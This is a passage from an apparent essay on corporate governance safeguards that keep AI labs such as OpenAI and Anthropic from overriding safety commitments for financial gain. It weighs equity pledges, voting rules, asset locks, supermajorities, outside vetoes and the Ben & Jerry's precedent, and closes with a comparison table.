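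Paying people in cash instead of equity makes them less tempted to stay silent, but it does little to prevent an override in other ways. For example, the founders who receive the warning still own their shares.

### Pledges to give shares away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a safety measure cut the share price by 10%, each founder's stake would lose about $2.3 billion, but the founder's family would bear only about $470 million of that. The other $1.9 billion would come out of future donations.

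The less a founder cares about other people, the more the pledge weakens her motive to vote for an override. In the voting formula, the pledge reduces W, her own payout from an override, by four-fifths, but the money she gives away counts as a benefit to others, which she weights by *a*. If she cares nothing for others, the override is worth only a fifth as much to her as before. If she values a stranger's dollar at half her own, it is worth three-fifths as much. If she values the two equally, the pledge doesn't change what the override is worth to her.

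A generous founder may even care more about the share price when the money is going to charity than when it was hers to keep. If she believes that $5,000 in donations saves a life, she could tell herself that a 10% fall in the share price would mean more than 370,000 fewer lives saved. That is a far more respectable reason to resist a safety measure than wanting more money for herself, so she may question it less.

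Fried and Reiter identify a similar motive among the directors of OpenAI's foundation, who can steer its share of the profits to causes they favour.

Giving the shares away sooner would help, provided the charity then sold them, because it would no longer lose money when the lab delays a model. The seven founders would keep control, since, as Lichtenberg explains, their votes come from a separate share. But they have pledged about $130 billion of shares, roughly 8% of the company, and selling that many would take years.

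Pledges also depend on founders being willing to make them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer then asked why Brockman hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's foundation.

### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

A lab can also let people keep their shares but bar them from voting when the shares create a conflict of interest. OpenAI (2019) announced such a rule when it set up its for-profit partnership. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including on payouts to those groups. Investors and employees also had to sign a statement that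 the mission came first, even if it cost them everything they had put in.

The rule did not specify who would decide whether a conflict existed, and it was easy to define a stake too narrowly. Sam Altman ran the business but held no direct equity, and he apparently counted as a director without a stake. In court in 2026, he confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

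In November 2023, the structure worked roughly as its designers intended when the board dismissed Altman despite the great risk to investors' money. But the rule applied only to the board, and employees and investors forced it to reinstate him without casting a vote.

The partnership itself lasted two more years. By 2025 investors had made tens of billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI replaced the partnership with a corporation that has ordinary shares and no cap on profits.

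The corporation's charter addresses conflicts of interest by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, calls this the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The campaign regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

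The newer rule is broader in that it applies to every director, with or without a stake. It is also much harder to enforce, because nobody can check whether a director thought about the share price before approving a launch, whereas anyone with the share register can check whether she owns shares. The experiments on biased judgment suggest that even she may not know whether the price influenced her. Most directors must also be independent of management and free of compromising interests, but the board decides which of its members qualify. A lab would do better to combine the two rules, so that directors with a stake don't vote on safety and the others may consider only the mission.

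### Asset locks

An asset lock prevents members from making a speculative gain by voting to dissolve, sell or convert their organization. Co-operatives UK's *Asset lock provisions* defines it as a rule in an organization's constitution that stops members from sharing out what is left after the organization repays its debts and members' own capital. British charities and community interest companies, a type of business set up to benefit a community, have such locks by law.

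Building societies had no lock on their reserves, so members could get a share by converting the society into a company. Charitable assignment later required new members to give any such windfall to charity, but a full lock would remove the windfall for all members. The John Lewis trust comes closest to showing that a full lock works, because its staff could not sell the business no matter how many of them wanted to.

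The UK's *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* allows the Treasury to make regulations that would extend asset locks to more mutuals. Under these regulations, a mutual could choose to restrict some or all of its assets to its own purposes. According to Parliament's notes to the bill, the regulations could cover cooperatives, some mutual insurers and friendly societies, which are member-owned savings and insurance bodies.

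The bill's sponsor told a committee in November 2022 that the bill was meant to reduce the incentive to demutualize, and regretted that the government had dropped much of the original proposal (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Members could still vote to convert, but they would have less to gain (mallowstreet, *New mutuals’ bill disincentivises demutualisation but does not prevent it*).

Even that protection has been slow to arrive. In September 2024, Co-operatives UK's *Non-distributable capital surplus in co-operative societies* still described the mechanism as a priority that "would" bring benefits. In *The Purpose of Mutual and Co-operative Business in Society*, the Building Societies Association also called on ministers to deliver the locks. The Act therefore provides no evidence yet of how members behave under a lock.

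American charity law restricts what a nonprofit can do with its assets, and this has already affected one AI lab. OpenAI's early restructuring proposals would have given the nonprofit roughly 10% to 20% of the business. It ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that this was fair, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The law protected the charity's wealth well, but that doesn't mean it protected the safety mission, because a fair price for giving up a safeguard doesn't replace the safeguard.

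An ordinary asset lock would do little at Anthropic. It would stop shareholders from dividing the company's reserves, but they could still profit from dropping a safety rule by selling their shares at the higher price.

### Supermajorities and delays

A high voting threshold has the best record against outsiders who campaign for a payout. No contested motion at a British building society reached the 75% that a conversion needed, but boards that wanted to convert usually won far more than 75% of the vote.

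Voting thresholds can obstruct safety as well as protect it. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter allowed certain board decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, to require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director elected by investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose four of the seven directors, or 57%. Fried and Reiter point out that the trust's majority might have been unable to make major decisions alone. A supermajority rule protects whatever is already in place, so a lab should require one for weakening a safety commitment but not for strengthening it.

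At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Under the ownership split announced in 2025, Microsoft would have needed the support of slightly less than half of the other shares outside the foundation to reach two-thirds. But the foundation can immediately replace anyone they remove, so the power is mainly a way to protest publicly.

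Notice periods give people time to learn what they are voting on. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. Anthropic's trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is very little time for four or five part-time trustees to study a merger.

A delay helps when someone uses it to defend the mission, but the record of delays is mixed. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff signed their letter before the board had explained itself. A month's pause might have let the directors make their case, but it would also have given Microsoft a month to hire the staff. At Bradford & Bingley, support for conversion rose in the fifteen months between the two ballots because the board had changed sides.

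### A veto from outside

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that an outsider can stop a lab from overriding a safeguard. In December 2024 the company announced that its nonprofit would become a large shareholder without control. Investors wanted a simpler company and had made funding conditional on the restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors, and it can veto changes to the company's public benefit purpose and certain major sales.

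The attorneys general blocked some changes, but they let OpenAI remove the profit caps and let nearly all the board's members serve both the nonprofit and the company. They now have the right to meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. This access is useful, but Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to confront the company when it matters.

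This kind of veto is also hard to copy. The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic's trust is a noncharitable purpose trust, so attorneys general presumably have no similar power over it.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an investor veto

Locking out equity holders is also risky, because nobody can then remove a guardian who makes bad decisions. Fried and Reiter base this argument on the history of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company known for its progressive politics.

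When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever could not dismiss these nine, who had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

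In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and customers, investors and the licensee also opposed the company. A year later Unilever permanently transferred the Israeli business to the licensee, which left Ben & Jerry's directors with no way to stop the sales.

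Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors endangered the investors' money, Altman returned, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left. They conclude that Anthropic was wise to let a supermajority of shareholders remove its trust. They think the threat of removal alone should restrain the trustees, and that investors would be unlikely to use the power if humanity really was at risk. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the guardians could push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far".

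Fried and Reiter explain why Hershey, which is controlled by a trust, and Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation, are poor evidence that self-appointed guardians and investors can coexist at an AI lab. The Hershey trust uses the chocolate company's profits to support a school, and most of the Novo Nordisk foundation's aims also depend on money from the drug company. Because these guardians want the same thing as investors, the two examples don't show what happens when a mission requires a company to earn less.

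The evidence for the investor veto is still thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and Ben & Jerry's does not clearly support their conclusion. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results at that time, and the headline of the news story they cite blamed rising commodity prices. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

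Later events suggest that the guardians had too little protection. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned and have challenged the changes in court. Ms. Magazine's *How Corporate Finance Took the Fun—and the Values—Out of Ben & Jerry’s* (2026) reports that Magnum also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and told it to leave its Vermont office by July 2026. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield had resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that the merger agreement had protected the mission "in perpetuity" and that this independence was gone.

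A commentary in Fortune (2026) blames the owners for the damage and attributes a fall of about 25% in Magnum's shares from their February high to the treatment of the brand. Many things move a share price, so this inference is as weak as blaming the guardians for the fall in Unilever's share price in 2021.

The more basic objection to the investor veto is that it returns the decision to the people with the most to gain from an override. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when the danger is real, but investors would have to recognize the danger first, and they have a financial reason to doubt it. Trustees need protection mostly when they see a risk that shareholders dispute. An investor veto would not have helped OpenAI's mission in 2023 either, because investors would have used it to bring back Altman, who returned anyway.

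Fried and Reiter accept that the veto weakens guardians' ability to protect society, and say they don't know whether fully protected guardians would be good for the public at OpenAI. Their advice is mainly for investors. They are right that trustees who answer to nobody are a risk, but someone without a financial stake could hold the power to remove them. A court or a public official could dismiss trustees for misconduct or neglect, and a separate independent body could appoint their replacements. That would discipline a bad guardian without asking shareholders to weigh safety against their own returns.

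### When staff can leave

None of these rules stops engineers from resigning. A guardian with no shares, complete control of the board and a charter that puts safety first may still lose if the staff can take their work elsewhere, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Fried and Reiter think the threat of resignations will also deter those directors' successors from halting a project, because its engineers could continue it at a rival or start their own company.

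Paying staff in cash instead of equity would weaken their financial motive for a walkout, but not the loyalty or fear that also drove OpenAI's staff. Rules binding every lab would do more, because engineers could not go elsewhere to continue work that the guardian had stopped. Fried and Reiter expect that, without such rules, companies without a guardian will take up any profitable projects that a guarded company abandons.

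| Safeguard | Route to an override it blocks | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for risk evaluators | Silence, by removing a motive for it | People without a stake voted far more fairly in Shayo and Harel's experiment | Managers who receive the warning still own shares |
| Pledges to give shares away | None fully, but founders gain less personally from any of them | Anthropic's founders accepted a short training delay after pledging | Founders may want to maximize what they give |
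| Votes only for directors without a stake | Formal votes in the boardroom | OpenAI's board acted against investors' interests in 2023 | Staff and investors reversed the decision in five days |
| Asset lock | Votes to sell or divide the assets | John Lewis's staff could not sell the business | Shareholders can still profit from a higher share price |
| Supermajority | Formal votes | No contested building society motion reached 75% | Leaders can often win over nearly everyone |
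| Delay | Rushed votes and, less reliably, threats to leave | Weak, since support for conversion rose between Bradford & Bingley's two votes | Opponents of the mission can use the time too |
| Veto by an attorney general or foundation | Formal votes and changes to the charter | OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in 2025 | Officials or directors must be willing to use it |
| Investor power to remove guardians | None, since it opens a formal vote | Ben & Jerry's directors harmed their own cause in 2021 | The people with most to gain make the decision |
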